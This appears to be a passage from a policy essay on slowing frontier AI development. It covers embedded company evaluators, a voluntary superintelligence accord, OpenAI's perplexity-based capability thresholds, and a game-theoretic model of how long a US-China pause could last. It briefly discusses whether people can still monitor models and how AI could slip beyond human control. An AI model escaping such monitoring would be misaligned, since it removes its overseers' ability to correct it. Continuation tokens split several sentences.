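Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that favour established companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of frightening people in order to capture regulators. UA.News reports that somebody leaked a draft bill in October 2026 that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the critics, saying that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is taking place in public.

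The terms of the June proposal also weaken the accusation. They cover only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt. SSI has no known revenue, but it would be covered once it spent enough of its $8 billion and trained a large enough model, which seems right for a company trying to build superintelligence.

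Anthropic is still working out its position on the pace of AI development. In its roadmap of 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for a law, and OpenAI followed. The evaluators check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

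thezvi writes that the promise has not entirely survived contact with reality. The companies are letting evaluators in, but not with everything an employee could see, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide.

Checking a delay is harder than checking a safeguard, because the evaluator has to know what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic says it would have started pretraining in November. An outsider can't tell whether the data and chips would have been ready by then, or whether the company had always expected the schedule to slip. A company could also announce an ambitious start date, miss it for ordinary reasons and call the delay a safety pause.

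An evaluator inside the company could settle much of this by reading the schedule before anyone decided to delay, and then checking which jobs ran on the reserved computers. This requires access to planning documents and computing logs, which are commercial secrets that companies are reluctant to share. But the evaluator wouldn't have to publish them, because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know only that the run hasn't started and that the computers aren't doing similar work under another name.

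### An accord and a ceiling on intelligence

The closest thing to an industry-wide commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. It also sets no speed limit, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. If the companies later agreed on a speed limit, the accord's auditors could check compliance.

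Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if nobody understood it. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that the two executives want the standards to apply across the industry, so that caution doesn't put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

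OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the correct next pieces of text, its perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). For example, a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress.

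Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One difficulty is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, the first could have a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 4, because the second spreads the same uncertainty over more pieces. Companies could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would also have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data.

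Predicting text is also only part of what makes a model powerful. Reinforcement learning can turn a model into a much better hacker without improving its perplexity, and a limit on each model's intelligence does not limit how many copies a company runs together. A large part of the danger at Hugging Face came from the number of agents. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, but UA.News points out that OpenAI's statement doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal is more specific about both.

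### Two countries and a clock

All of these rules would leave a foreign rival free to carry on. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic pacing with chip export controls and talks with China. He also welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House and China agreed to in September, which is useful after an accident but won't reveal a secret training run. thezvi thinks the American lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei believes.

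Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a mutual pause between two countries could last if either could cheat. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has discovered. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

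If both countries pause, they save money and reduce the danger to themselves, but each is tempted to continue in secret. Whether the deal can last depends on the following steps:

1. A country that discovers cheating can restart its own development, but only if it finds out early enough. The time it has to act is the response window.
2. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Both countries will pay for that monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from the deal. In Gan's main example, they stop being willing when the window falls below 6.89 months.
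3. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. Because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year, so a country that cheats after two years can do research four times as fast as at the start.
4. The time the follower would need to reach the frozen frontier therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. It drops below 6.89 months, and the deal stops being worth its cost, after 18.9 months.

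The result is sensitive to the cost of monitoring:

| Assumption | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries verifiably do matching safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Agreement is also harder when the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

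Gan's minimum of 17.2 months for the safety work would only just fit into the 18.9 months of the main example. If safety research were a tenth less productive than he assumes, the work would no longer fit. Matching safety research would leave more time, and two countries pausing for safety would presumably be doing some. Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any period in the table. But these periods are limited because computing keeps growing, so a deal that also stopped that growth would lengthen them or remove the limit. The threat in *AI 2040* to destroy new computing capacity might have a similar effect.

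These dates depend on what Gan assumes each country would gain or lose, and nobody knows how the American or Chinese government would value those outcomes. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in his model, so the two countries may fail to reach an agreement even if a workable one exists.

Gan finds that if the leading country slows down alone while the follower keeps racing, a limit on monthly risk and a waiting period both make the leader's own development safer but raise the global risk of catastrophe. Both policies slow the leader late in the process, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. Requiring minimum shares of computing for customers and safety avoids this by spreading the delay more evenly. Amodei favours a waiting period and a ban on dangerous models without safeguards. These would probably also cause most of their delay late, so his proposals depend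 more than he suggests on keeping China well behind. Gan also finds that the follower takes longer to catch up if its own research or its access to the leader's discoveries is cut, which is a good argument for export controls and better security.

### Which rules make room for a long wait

Most of these proposals suit the generational plan. Risk assessments, mandatory tests and the accord's audits would make it harder for a company to cut safety work before a launch, and they would put its rivals under similar obligations. Altman and Brockman's thresholds fit the plan even better, because a developer has to justify each step before taking the next. The same thresholds would make a one-shot plan difficult to finish, because a contained model might design a successor several thresholds above itself, and the developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate for a kind of system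 nobody had studied.

A 60-to-90-day waiting period would also steady the sequence of releases. It is too short for a one-shot plan unless an agency extends it, which Amodei would allow.

Amodei's two options for pacing would affect a long contained period differently. If the law forbade models above a certain capability until their safeguards were adequate, a one-shot developer could stay just below the limit and work on its design. Its rivals could catch up but not overtake it. But the wait would end as soon as any rival satisfied the regulator, and that rival might have a much simpler design to defend. A cap on computing for capability research would lengthen the developer's lead. If it halved everyone's speed, a rival four months behind would need eight months to catch up. The developer would get the extra four months without having to persuade anyone that its unfinished work was safe,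 though a foreign rival outside the cap would be closing the gap throughout.

Only an international agreement could provide a delay of well over a year, and the countries would need a way to check what happened inside each other's laboratories. This is especially awkward under a one-shot plan, because the developer has to keep its methods secret from thieves while showing foreign inspectors enough to prove that it isn't building a stronger model. The plan's final step is to build such a model, so the agreement would have to settle in advance who may build it and who gets to use it.
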